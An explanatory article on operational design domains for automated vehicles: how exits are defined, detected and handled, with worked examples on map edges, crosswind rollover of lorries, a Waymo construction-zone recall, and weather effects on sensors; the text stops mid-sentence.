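# Leaving the operational design domain in automated driving: how people and vehicles detect it, and why sudden weather makes it dangerous

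## What an operational design domain is and what counts as leaving it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including the places, roads, speeds, traffic, hours and weather. A slow passenger shuttle's ODD may cover a few fixed city routes, while the ODD of a motorway feature in a private car may cover divided motorways in dry weather. A vehicle leaves its ODD when the conditions around it no longer match those it was designed for. Either a person then has to take over the driving or the vehicle has to stop somewhere safe.

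The usual definition of the ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers mostly call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a given system or feature is "specifically designed to function", including limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The manufacturer chooses the limits. A newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 with plainer descriptions of the levels of automation and a note that the document "is not a safety standard". J3016 defines terms, and a manufacturer can comply with it fully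 while setting a reckless rain limit.

An ODD belongs to a feature, not to a car. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept for writing ODDs in a computer-readable form, states that each feature has exactly one ODD, though one car may have several features. (ASAM is a non-profit association that writes data formats for vehicle development and testing.) The British specification PAS 1883 provides a vocabulary for describing what an ODD contains. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organisation, lists the vocabulary's three headings as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

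Real specifications can be short. One of SAE International's examples limits a vehicle to a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The specification below, for an invented driverless delivery van, covers all the usual attributes.

| Attribute | Limit for the van |
|---|---|
| Place | One mapped district of a European city |
| Road type | Paved public streets, no motorways |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h |
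| Traffic | Mixed, including cyclists and pedestrians |
| Time of day | 06:00 to 22:00 |
| Weather | Rain up to 10 mm an hour; no snow, no fog |

### Who has to notice, and who has to respond

SAE International defines the driving task as what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The definition excludes choosing where and when to travel. A system could therefore perform the whole driving task flawlessly without having any part in the decision to set out into a storm.

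An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, which puts it at Level 3, 4 or 5 of the SAE scale. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human is still the driver and supervises it throughout. A Level 3 ADS drives within its operational design domain (ODD) while a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road, stays available to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS also drives within its ODD but does not need anyone to be available to take over. A Level 5 ADS has no ODD limits, so it cannot leave its ODD.

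Fallback is the response when the ADS can no longer keep driving, because of a failure or because the vehicle is leaving its ODD. Either the person takes over the driving, or the person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Who is responsible for fallback depends on the level of automation, as follows.

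| Level | Who must notice the ODD limit | Who must respond | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver | The driver takes over the whole task at once |
| 3 | The ADS, which must ask for help in time | The fallback-ready user | The user drives on, or stops the vehicle if necessary |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | A minimal risk condition, unless someone on board is able and willing to drive |

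Level 3 is awkward because the ADS has to notice that the vehicle is leaving its domain, while the user has to respond. SAE International expects the ADS to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to take over. It expects the user to be "receptive" to that request without monitoring anything, much as people hear a fire alarm without having listened for it. The user must also react unprompted to an evident vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre, but has no similar duty for the weather. A user who never saw the sky darken has therefore not failed in the role, and if the ADS misses the rain, the design makes nobody else responsible for detecting it. As a last resort, some vehicles have a separate function that brings them to a controlled stop in their own path if the user ignores a request.

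A Level 4 vehicle may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, pulling out of traffic, or driving itself back to a depot, depending on what has gone wrong and where. The risk is minimal only compared with the other available options, so a van stopped in a lane open to traffic can qualify.

Designers assign these roles, but people and machines may not fulfil them. Some will become binding in China on 1 July 2027, when a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect with requirements for triggering and carrying out minimum-risk strategies, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

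### The moment of exit

ASAM distinguishes the ODD from the "operational domain", which is the actual conditions around the vehicle. Under this definition, the vehicle leaves the ODD when those conditions fall outside it, whether or not anyone notices.

SAE International is less strict about what counts as leaving the ODD. According to its 2021 edition, some conditions, such as bad weather and obscured lane lines, change quickly during a drive, and a brief change is not necessarily an "ODD exit" because the ADS determines when the change calls for fallback. It gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the feature continues by using its digital map, its other sensors or the path of the car ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the user to take over.

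ASAM's reading is better for safety work because it separates the fact that conditions have passed the limit from the vehicle's need to respond. Without that separation, nobody could count the exits that a system missed. The looser reading makes the exit depend partly on the system's own judgement, so a system that failed to detect the change would not count as having left its domain. The looser reading does have a practical advantage, because a system that stopped operating at every worn patch of paint would be useless, and a needless stop on a motorway is itself a hazard. But a maker who wants that tolerance can write it into the limit, for instance by allowing gaps in the lane lines of up to a set number of seconds.

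Operating outside the ODD is not always a malfunction. SAE International accepts that an ADS may do so for a short time while it performs the fallback. The ADS has to keep driving for the vehicle to reach the roadside.

### Faults, unfamiliar inputs and hard situations

People easily confuse leaving the operational design domain with other kinds of trouble, partly because the vehicle's behaviour can look the same to someone on the pavement. The example of the invented van helps to tell them apart.

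Suppose first that light rain is falling, 2 mm an hour, and a film of mud covers the van's lidar, the sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. Every line of the specification still holds, so the van is inside its ODD, but the van itself has changed. SAE International classes this sort of trouble as a system failure, a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part. Its examples are a failed camera and a failed radar. One could dispute whether mud is a malfunction, but it belongs with these examples because it travels with the vehicle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) likewise lists sensor faults and rain heavier than the designers anticipated as separate causes of abnormal sensor data.

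The software that interprets the sensors may be unable to tell a dirty lidar from a cloudburst, and either can require fallback. If the lidar is dirty, someone can wipe it so the van can continue in the same rain, or the operator can send another van. A cloudburst stops every van in the district, but the operator might have been able to anticipate it from a forecast.

Suppose the van encounters a road sign it does not recognise. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish several ways a sign can be unfamiliar. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a vehicle built for the European market. A rare European sign is within the ODD, but the training images may have included too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn some signs because of how its developers trained it.

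Engineers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution", which is easily confused with leaving the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three cases: violations of the ODD, inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and errors on inputs that resemble the training data. They propose a different kind of check for each. The rare sign is an example of the second case, so a function that compares clock, map and rainfall with the specification would not react to it, however badly the van then behaved.

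The downpour is the easy case to classify. The stated limit is 10 mm of rain an hour and the rate reaches 30, so the van leaves its ODD when the rate passes 10, even if it is still driving smoothly and nothing on board has measured the rain. If the burst lasts only twenty seconds, the van has left its ODD and returned under ASAM's reading, but it may never have left under SAE International's.

A situation can be difficult without being outside the ODD. For example, a child might run out between parked cars, in daylight and light rain, on a street in the mapped district. SAE International counts urgent responses to such events as part of normal operation. If the vehicle hits the child, it has failed in conditions its makers undertook to handle, and they cannot attribute the failure to leaving the ODD. ASAM makes a related distinction between the ODD, which defines the setting, and a scenario,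 which defines how the people and vehicles in that setting behave. A system can even need help while still inside its ODD. In one SAE example, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its ODD, cannot find a way around them, and receives a new path from a distant member of staff, which is a form of remote assistance.

### The written limit and the real one

Somebody chose the limit of ten millimetres an hour. The van's driving does not suddenly get worse at that point, and its real limit shifts with speed, light, road surface and the state of its tyres. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, write that ODDs "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. Setting a range for a single parameter can be simple, but they consider it almost impossible to define in advance how parameters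 affect one another in a process as complex as weather.

A vehicle can therefore be unsafe while inside its written ODD. The van's specification permits rain, driving at 50 km/h and driving after dark, but doesn't address the three together. It also omits standing water, so the van may still meet every listed condition when an underpass has flooded after an hour of permitted rain.

ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, and asks only that the specification place every attribute in its chosen vocabulary either inside or outside the boundary. A manufacturer can also treat anything unlisted as forbidden. The specification then covers every condition, but a vehicle still has to detect an unlisted condition, such as standing water, to determine that it has left the domain.

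The van may also drive well outside its ODD, for example in rain of 11 mm an hour on an empty, straight street at 20 km/h. Dario and colleagues note that a model can generalise beyond the ODD, but they leave such cases out of their scheme because they think nobody should give the model those inputs.

Their own experiment, on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, shows how much a written ODD can differ from the system it describes. They compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images with their stated ODD and found only 7,868 of them, about 64 per cent, inside it. This comparison covered only the aircraft's position and attitude. The ODD also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the images carried no weather records. When the researchers added artificial fog to test images, their ODD monitor (the function that compares current conditions with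 the ODD) therefore could not detect it. The proportion comes from one aviation dataset and will not carry over to cars, but the weather problem could, because a monitor cannot detect that a limit has been crossed if nothing measures the relevant condition.

Christensen and colleagues would rather draw the boundary from records of operation than from expert judgement. Each recorded condition *x*ᵢ that counts as inside the ODD becomes an anchor, with a local score αᵢ(*x*) that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

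α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*)),

and a new condition *x* counts as inside when α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. Records marked as outside force the nearby scores down. The resulting shape can follow combinations of parameters that a table of separate ranges cannot express. The researchers have tested the method on synthetic data and one aviation case, and it still depends on someone having sorted the records correctly. A boundary drawn around past operation also has little to offer about a storm heavier than any in the records.

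The written limit is crude, but unlike the real limit, it can trigger fallback. ASAM argues for clear boundaries for this reason. The margin still has to be chosen, since a van with a limit set well inside its real ability will stop unnecessarily, while a limit set close to that ability leaves little room for a late reaction.

### From changed conditions to safety

Fraunhofer describes how engineers intend the sequence to work. The system continuously checks actual conditions against the ODD, detects an exit, and starts a prepared fallback, such as driving to a nearby roadside parking area to wait for instructions. A four-step version is more useful for working out where things go wrong.

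1. Conditions change and pass the limit.
2. Someone or something detects the change. This may be an ODD monitor, a driver, a remote worker or a dispatcher.
3. A person or the system decides what to do: continue, slow down, hand over, stop.
4. The vehicle reaches safety, with a human driving it or in a minimal risk condition.

In the SAE lane-line example, the sequence ends without harm at the third step, when the system detects the missing lines and continues driving, whereas with the fogged runway images it did not go beyond the first step.

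The time a vehicle spends outside its ODD before reaching safety is the sum of three intervals:

time outside = (detection − limit passed) + (decision − detection) + (safety − decision).

If the rain passes the van's limit at noon, and the van takes 40 seconds to detect this, 5 to decide to stop and another 75 to reach a parking bay, it spends two minutes in conditions it was not designed to drive in. The first interval can also be negative. If the van received a warning three minutes before noon and then took the same 80 seconds to decide and park, it would be parked 100 seconds before the rain passed the limit. SAE International's division of roles relies on such foresight, since the Level 3 system must ask for help, and the Level 4 system must begin its fallback, when the vehicle is *about to* exceed its limits. A better rain sensor shortens only the first interval, and a van that detects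 the downpour promptly may still have no parking bay within reach.

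## Two contrasting limits: the edge of the map and high wind

The edge of the map is the easiest ODD limit to foresee and high wind is one of the hardest, although a specification can state either in a single line. A van whose ODD covers one mapped district can check before it sets off whether a trip would cross the boundary, but it cannot check whether it will meet a gust above its wind limit on the way.

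### How a vehicle stays on its map

The vehicle needs a stored boundary, which engineers call a geofence. This can be a line around an area, but a list of permitted roads is more useful because a district may contain roads the vehicle should not use. The *NDS.Live Specification* (NDS Association, 2026) describes a digital map standard built on such a list. A server marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given driving system. The vehicle must never activate the system on a prohibited road, and on an allowed road it still checks conditions with its own sensors first. Permission can also depend on the time of day, as in a lane that reverses direction.

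The boundary is simplest to apply in route planning. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, says in its own *Driverless Safety Report 2025* that its software prohibits autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricts routes by road speed, road type and traffic controls. If the planner excludes forbidden roads, the vehicle stays away from the edge on an ordinary trip. The edge becomes a problem when the vehicle cannot follow its planned route, perhaps because a skip is blocking the street or a police officer is waving traffic down a side road.

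The vehicle then compares its estimated position with the boundary. It has to measure the distance left along the road, since a straight line to the boundary could be much shorter or cross a river. To stop in time, it must start reacting while the distance left is still at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the vehicle's speed, t the time it takes to decide, a its braking rate and e the possible error in its position.

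Suppose the delivery van is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), needs 2 seconds to decide, brakes gently at 2 m/s² and can locate itself to within 2 m. It travels 28 m while deciding and 48 m while braking, so with the 2 m position error it must start reacting at least 78 m from the edge. It would then stop in a traffic lane, which is a poor place to stop. If the last turning that stays inside the district is 250 m before the edge and the van takes it at 20 km/h, the van needs about 70 m to decide and slow down. It must therefore start rerouting 320 m from the edge, which is 23 seconds before it would cross at 50 km/h.

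Position error along the road hardly affects this calculation. If the van loses its satellite signal between tall buildings and the error grows to 30 m, both trigger points move 28 m further from the edge, which is two seconds of driving. A sideways error of the same size is worse, because a motorway and its service road may run 15 m apart, and the van can't determine from position alone which one it is on. Braking earlier doesn't help with that, so the van has to identify the road in some other way, such as from its lane markings or signs.

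A lorry at 75 mph, the highest speed limit in the ODD that Aurora published for 2025, would need about 440 m to decide and stop if it braked at 1.5 m/s². The last motorway exit could be several kilometres before the edge of the map, so the lorry would have to decide minutes ahead. It can do so because the boundary doesn't move and the planned route shows where the lorry will reach it.

### When the map no longer matches the road

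A road closure inside the mapped area is harder to detect. The vehicle's position estimate is correct, the road is marked as permitted on the stored map, and the edge of the area may be many kilometres away, so every check described so far passes.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled the automated driving systems of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after some of them drove into closed parts of freeways. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where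 construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. Its description of the defect gives two explanations joined by "and/or": the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the second is a failure to detect the change. If the vehicle recognised the cones and still drove between them to avoid something else, it made the wrong decision, and a better detector would not have helped. Waymo did not state in the filing how many of the events each explanation covers.

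Waymo's first report to NHTSA, filed on 17 June, described the remedy only in outline, and the 2 July update added details. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more suitable priority over other hazards, slows the vehicle when it may be in one, and improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to allow more remote assistance if a vehicle enters one. The company began updating vehicles on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. These are Waymo's statements, and the filing includes no test results for the new software.

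The filing never mentions maps, so it doesn't show that an outdated map caused the events. But the Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the taxis set off. Under an arrangement like the NDS Association's, a server that received notice of the closure could have marked the ramp as prohibited for those hours. The onboard software mattered more in the Bay Area, where the vehicles had to respond to cones in front of them.

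Fleets can also learn of a closure from their own vehicles. Aurora writes that when one of its vehicles comes to a closed lane, the company can update the map and share the change with all the others. This works only if the first vehicle recognises the closure. If it doesn't, the next vehicle may make the same mistake.

Whether these events were ODD exits depends on how Waymo defines its ODD, which the filing does not give. Some ODDs include roadworks. Aurora, for example, lists work zones with cones and barriers among the conditions it expected its lorries to handle by the end of 2025. But it is hard to imagine an ODD that would allow a taxi to drive at speed in a lane closed to all traffic.

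### The force of a crosswind

The delivery van's specification has no entry for wind. To add one sensibly, its makers would need to know how hard the wind pushes and how much the van can withstand. The sideways force is

F = ½ρCAv²,

where ρ is the density of the air, C a side-force coefficient that depends on the vehicle's shape and the angle of the wind, A the area of the vehicle's side and v the wind speed. With ρ = 1.2 kg/m³, C = 1 and A = 44 m², roughly the side of a box trailer, the force is 10.6 kN at 20 m/s and 23.8 kN at 30 m/s. The wind speed has risen by half and the force has more than doubled, because it depends on the square of the speed.

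A coefficient of 1 is too low for an articulated lorry. In *Wind-tunnel characterisation of road-vehicles in crosswind conditions*, Araya Reyes, Lechiguero Pardo and colleagues (2026) measured the forces on 1:8 scale models in Milan. With the wind square to the side, the coefficients were 14.3 for the trailer and 3.3 for the tractor. These are large because the researchers used the same nominal area of 5 m² for every vehicle. Using the lorry's whole side outline, 16.5 m by 4 m, the combined coefficient is about 1.34. The force on the whole lorry is then 21 kN at 20 m/s and 48 kN at 30 m/s, about twice the illustrative values, partly because the area is also larger. The tunnel's air was much smoother than natural wind, so these are baseline values.

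Those forces apply to a parked lorry. When a lorry drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) through a 20 m/s crosswind, the air meets it at 28 m/s from 45 degrees off straight ahead. The Milan coefficients for that angle add up to 14.0, and the side force rises from 21 to 34 kN, an increase of about 60 per cent with no change in the wind.

### Empty and loaded trailers

Strong wind can push a lorry out of its lane or tip it over. Baker and Soper (2018), in *The calculation of the overturning wind speed of large road vehicles*, concentrate on overturning, which accounted for 47 per cent of injury accidents in one severe British storm, against about 19 per cent for sideways sliding. In their model, the lorry is a rigid body that overturns when the wheels facing the wind have lost nearly all their load. For a stationary lorry in a pure crosswind, this happens at a gust speed of

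c = √(αMgp / (ρC_R Ah)),

where M is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, p half the distance between the left and right wheels, C_R a coefficient for the overturning moment, A the side area and h the height. The factor α, here 0.9, is the share of the load that the wheels must lose.

The gust speed needed to overturn a lorry rises with the square root of its mass, so a lorry with two and a half times the mass can withstand a gust about 1.6 times as fast. Baker and Soper put this speed at 34.3 m/s for an empty articulated lorry of 16 tonnes and 54.2 m/s for a full one of 40 tonnes. For lorries travelling at 90 km/h in the worst wind direction, their formula lowers these figures to about 28 and 49 m/s. The full lorry would be safe from overturning in almost any storm on an ordinary road, while the empty one could overturn in a severe gale.

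Billing (2019), in *The Effect of Wind on Heavy Vehicles*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating lorries common in Canada. In a steadily rising wind, an empty five-axle lorry travelling at 100 km/h rolled over when the wind reached 84 km/h (23 m/s). Billing then added four-second gusts and varied the load. He measured the risk of rollover with the load transfer ratio, which is 0 when both sides of the lorry carry equal weight and 1 when the wheels on one side carry none. The performance standard he used allows a ratio of up to 0.60. The table shows his results for a lorry at 40 km/h.

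| Payload | Steady 60 km/h wind | 60 km/h wind with gusts | 80 km/h wind with gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.86 | Rolls over |
| 6,800 kg | 0.21 | 0.52 | Rolls over |
| 11,340 kg | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Gusts matter as much as load. The empty lorry is well within the standard in a steady 60 km/h wind but far outside it when the same wind is gusting. Billing thinks driving with an empty trailer is feasible in a steady wind of up to about 75 km/h, but risky above about 50 km/h if the wind gusts strongly. He estimates that these lorries carry less than 6,800 kg on about 15 per cent of trips.

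A load can make a lorry steadier in wind without making it steadier in a bend. According to *Rollover of Heavy Commercial Vehicles*, a fully loaded American lorry may tip in a bend at a sideways acceleration of only 0.25 g if its cargo fills the trailer to the roof, compared with about 0.5 g if the cargo is dense and low. An ADS that used only the total weight could therefore allow correctly for the wind and still take a windy bend too fast.

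Billing's findings on the effect of driving speed differ from Baker and Soper's. Billing's empty trailer was slightly steadier at 100 km/h than at 40 km/h in the same wind, whereas Baker and Soper's lorry overturns in a weaker wind the faster it goes. The Milan measurements support Baker and Soper, at least on the size of the side force. It is safer to assume that slowing down helps, and driving slower also leaves more time to correct the steering.

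A wind limit such as 20 m/s is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it means steady wind or gusts, and how long the gusts last. Billing's 50 km/h is the steady wind beneath the gusts, while Baker and Soper's figures are for gusts lasting one to three seconds, so the two can't be compared directly. The limit also has to depend on the vehicle's load, and perhaps on the wind's direction. *Impact of crosswinds and truck weight on rollover propensity* found that on roads that both curve and slope, the danger was greatest in wind at 120 degrees, not at right angles. The entry in Aurora's list of expected conditions is only "Rain and heavy wind", with no speed, load or direction.

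### Ways of knowing the wind

Roadside stations measure wind directly, and a traffic authority can act on the measurements. Baker and Soper describe the rules on the Queensferry Bridge in Scotland, where a 40 mph speed limit applies when gusts exceed 50 mph, and high-sided vehicles may not cross when gusts exceed 70 mph (31.3 m/s). They find these limits sensible, but by their own formula an empty articulated lorry at 40 mph could overturn at about 30.5 m/s, just below the threshold for the ban, although they designed the method to be cautious. The ban also treats empty and full lorries alike. Caltrans, California's transport department, has outlined research into closures based on weight.

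A weather station measures wind at one point and one height. Meteorologists normally quote wind at 10 m above the ground. *ADAS and autonomous driving*, a product page from the weather company Xweather, lists wind at 2 m instead, along with the probability of a lorry blowing over. The side of an articulated lorry reaches up to 4 m, so neither height matches it exactly. A station may also report an average, and Billing's results show how much the risk can differ between two winds with the same average.

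Forecasts cover the road ahead, so they give the longest lead time (the interval between the first usable warning and the moment when conditions pass the limit), but they are weak on local detail. Xweather, which has an interest in the argument because it sells more detailed forecasts, argues that regional reports do not show where gusts at vehicle height become dangerous. Its example is the route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, where exposed stretches can have crosswind gusts above 35 mph together with heavy rain. Winds can indeed be very different on a bridge deck and on the sheltered road leading to it.

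An anemometer on the lorry measures the wind at the lorry's location, relative to the moving vehicle. This relative wind determines the force on the lorry, but the system has to subtract the lorry's own motion to compare the reading with a limit stated as ordinary wind speed. If the lorry is driving at 20 m/s in a 20 m/s crosswind, the instrument should show 28 m/s at 45 degrees. If air bending around the cab shifts that angle by five degrees, the calculated crosswind becomes 21.7 m/s. That error is tolerable, but a more serious problem is that the anemometer detects a gust only once it has reached the lorry.

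A vehicle without an anemometer can infer the wind from its own behaviour. In a steady crosswind, the ADS has to hold the steering slightly to one side to keep the vehicle straight, and a gust changes the vehicle's yaw, its rotation about a vertical axis. But a sloping road surface, an uneven load or a soft tyre can also require steady correction. Vehicles also respond differently to wind. Araya Reyes and colleagues found that crosswinds tend to turn a saloon car away from the wind, but turn a small lorry towards it at most wind angles.

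In *Impact of Wind Forces on Heavy Truck Stability*, Balsom, Wilson and Hildebrand (2005) drove an empty lorry fitted with accelerometers around a motorway ramp in New Brunswick and obtained 50 usable runs. In the slowest runs on the first bend, the trailer's average peak sideways acceleration rose from 0.157 g in near-calm air to 0.291 g in wind of about 22 km/h. The drivers could not feel this wind, which suggests that a sensor could pick up wind that a person misses. But the rise is too large for the wind alone to explain. The Milan coefficients imply that a 22 km/h crosswind would push a 16-tonne lorry at that speed with about 4 kN, adding only 0.02 g. Other differences probably account for much of the rest, because the strong-wind runs took place on one day in March and the calm runs on two days in November, with two drivers.

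They also recorded brief peaks, one of 0.58 g, that exceeded the lorry's calculated rollover threshold. The peaks lasted less than 0.2 seconds, which was too short to tip the lorry. The researchers could not tell whether gusts had caused them. Their equipment took a reading only every 0.2 seconds, so each peak may be a single reading. An ADS that treated every such reading as a gust would often stop for no reason. The researchers recommended adding an anemometer to the lorry.

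Even perfect measurements of the tractor would miss some of the danger to the trailer. In Billing's simulations, a gusting 60 km/h wind pushed the rear axle of an empty trailer 0.76 m out of line with the front axle at a driving speed of 40 km/h. An offset of 0.46 m is enough to bring the rear of the trailer within 8 cm of the edge of a Canadian lane. The trailer can therefore extend into the next lane while the tractor is centred in its own and its steering appears to be under control.

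All these methods work least well where shelter suddenly ends, such as at a bridge tower, the end of a cutting or a gap between hills. Baker and Soper exclude passing bridge towers from their method because the forces change too quickly for it. A 16.5 m lorry at 25 m/s moves completely out of shelter in about 0.7 seconds. According to earlier research cited by Balsom and colleagues, a lorry rolls over if the sideways load stays above its threshold for more than about half a second. The whole event can therefore take little more than a second, less than the two seconds allowed just for the delivery van's decision to stop.

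### Fixed places and moving air

A map's boundary is fixed, while wind strength changes from minute to minute. But the places where wind is most dangerous are also fixed, so an operator can mark a bridge or a mountain gap on the map and use the latest wind report to decide whether vehicles may cross it. The NDS Association says its off-board system can take adverse weather and temporary closures into account. The Waymo recall shows that a fixed boundary does not guarantee that the roads inside it will stay open.

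A vehicle can calculate its distance to the edge of the map at any moment from its position and the stored boundary, including for roads it has not reached. But it can measure wind only where it has an instrument, when the wind is already pushing on it. A forecast can give the likely strength of gusts on a bridge two hours ahead, but not the exact second a gust will hit.

The two limits need different safety margins. At the map edge, the margin can be a distance in which to brake or turn. Braking cannot protect a lorry from a gust that tips it over in a second, so the margin for wind has to be in wind speed. The operator must set the wind limit for driving low enough that the strongest likely gust on the most exposed stretch stays below the speed that would overturn the lorry with its current load. This will keep the lorry parked on many days when that gust never comes.

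## How the vehicle recognises rain, fog, snow and water beyond its limits

Rain, fog and snow usually build up over minutes, unlike a gust, which can tip a lorry over in about a second. An onboard ODD monitor therefore has a fair chance of detecting them before they exceed the vehicle's limits. But the same weather degrades the cameras and lidar that the monitor relies on. With standing water, the sensors may not show how deep it is even when they are all working perfectly.

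### From a reading to a decision

The delivery van's specification allows rain of up to 10 mm an hour. To enforce that limit, its monitor would go through five steps.

1. It collects readings related to rain, such as the output of a rain sensor, the number of stray lidar echoes and the latest report from a weather station.
2. It combines them into an estimate, for instance 7 mm an hour with a possible error of 2 mm either way.
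3. It compares the estimate with the limit, allowing for the error. With an error of 2 mm it has to react at 8 mm, since the true rate could already be 10.
4. It checks that the change is more than a flicker.
5. It triggers an action, such as slowing down, asking a person to take over or starting the fallback.

The fourth step matters because a monitor with a single threshold at 8 mm changes its output three times if four successive estimates are 7.8, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.2 mm. One remedy is to report an exit only after the estimate has stayed above 8 mm for ten seconds. Another is a double threshold, where the monitor reports an exit at 8 mm and withdraws the report only when the estimate falls below 6 mm. The first remedy delays the report at the start of every real downpour, and at 50 km/h the van covers 139 m in those ten seconds. The double threshold is usually better because it adds no delay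 at the start, although it keeps the van parked for longer afterwards.

In their review of monitoring research, *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, Subramanian and Büker (2024) add a state between inside and outside the ODD, in which the vehicle is at risk of leaving it. For the van, this state might begin when rainfall reaches 6 mm an hour and is still rising. The van could then slow down and look for a parking bay without abandoning the trip.

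The limit can also change during a trip. At the University of Waterloo, Colwell (2018) built a proof-of-concept monitor that adjusts it, presented in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. As Subramanian and Büker describe the method, the system keeps a restricted domain inside the full ODD and shrinks it when parts of the vehicle deteriorate. If the front camera is impaired, for example, the system removes from the restricted domain everything the vehicle needs that camera to detect. A van with mud on its lidar would then have a lower rain limit than a clean one.

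Each step can fail separately. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the steps as separate claims in a safety case for automated lorries driving between depots. The developer has to show that the system classifies each condition correctly, recognises when the conditions together put the lorry outside its operational design domain, and responds with a minimal-risk manoeuvre. One proposed check after launch is how often the system misses snowfall. This check would not reveal cases where a vehicle detects the hazard but responds wrongly, as happened in San Antonio.

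### Measuring the weather directly

The most obvious way to detect that conditions have exceeded a limit is to measure them in the same units as the limit. A rain gauge does this for rain, but slowly. A common type tips a small bucket for every 0.2 mm of rain, so at 10 mm an hour it tips once every 72 seconds. Optical sensors on the windscreen react faster, but a moving vehicle drives into rain that would otherwise have fallen in front of it, so the software has to correct for speed.

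Engineers often sort the measurements into classes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for automated parking that uses three classes of rain: light up to 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.7 mm, and heavy above that. The monitor also sorts fog by visibility into five grades, the worst of which is below 60 m. A monitor that recorded only the class could not enforce the van's limit of 10 mm, because that limit falls inside "heavy".

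Their monitor feeds the observed conditions into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of linked events depend on one another. The network produces a confidence score for the software that detects pedestrians and other objects, and a measure of that score's uncertainty. They also used simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, and the results show why a person should check such limits. One published rule places the vehicle outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h in certain light and visibility, while another places it inside above 56.64 km/h in the same light and visibility if rain is low.

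Even with a correct rain rate, the vehicle cannot work out how far it can see from that rate alone. Two storms with the same rate can have drops of different sizes, and spray from a lorry ahead can blind a camera after the rain has stopped.

### What bad weather does to cameras, lidar and radar

Water on a camera lens blurs the image, lowers its contrast and makes bright lights look larger than they are. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) includes a camera image in which the headlights of an oncoming lorry appear on top of the grass between the carriageways. Ice can block the lens altogether. Lidar light bounces off raindrops and snowflakes, and the echoes form what looks like a cloud around the vehicle.

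Rain also shortens the range of lidar. The energy that returns from an object is roughly

E = k r η / R²,

where r is the share of light that the object reflects, η the share that survives the trip through the air, R the distance and k a constant for the instrument. The lidar detects the object only if E exceeds a minimum. If rain lets through a quarter of the light, the greatest detectable distance is half what it would be in clear air. A dark car that reflects a quarter as much light as a pale one halves it again, so a range that the lidar achieves on road signs is no guarantee for dark cars.

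Fog barely affects automotive radar, because the radar's waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. Large raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal. Radar can still measure the distance to a car ahead when the camera cannot, and Subramanian and Büker describe a lane-keeping design that switches to radar for this when conditions leave its ODD. But radar cannot detect painted lane lines, so it cannot replace the camera for steering.

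Although these effects make driving harder, the vehicle can use its own loss of range or contrast as evidence of the weather. Aurora writes that its software constantly assesses the range and quality of its sensor data. According to the company, the lorry drives at normal speed in clear conditions and slows down in degraded ones. In severe conditions it looks for a safe place to stop and alerts the company's command centre. The lorry also has nozzles that clean the lenses with air and washer fluid. Cleaning could also help identify why an image is poor, since one that clears after a wash had dirt or water on the lens, while one that stays grey probably has fog in front of it. Aurora's description is a company statement from before its commercial launch and includes no detection rates.

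Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, turned the loss of range into a speed limit. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from a system's limited abilities and not from faults.) Their monitor was an early attempt to cover weather, road condition and vehicle behaviour in one design. Its weather part sets the speed so that the vehicle can stop for a stationary vehicle within the distance that the lidar can detect:

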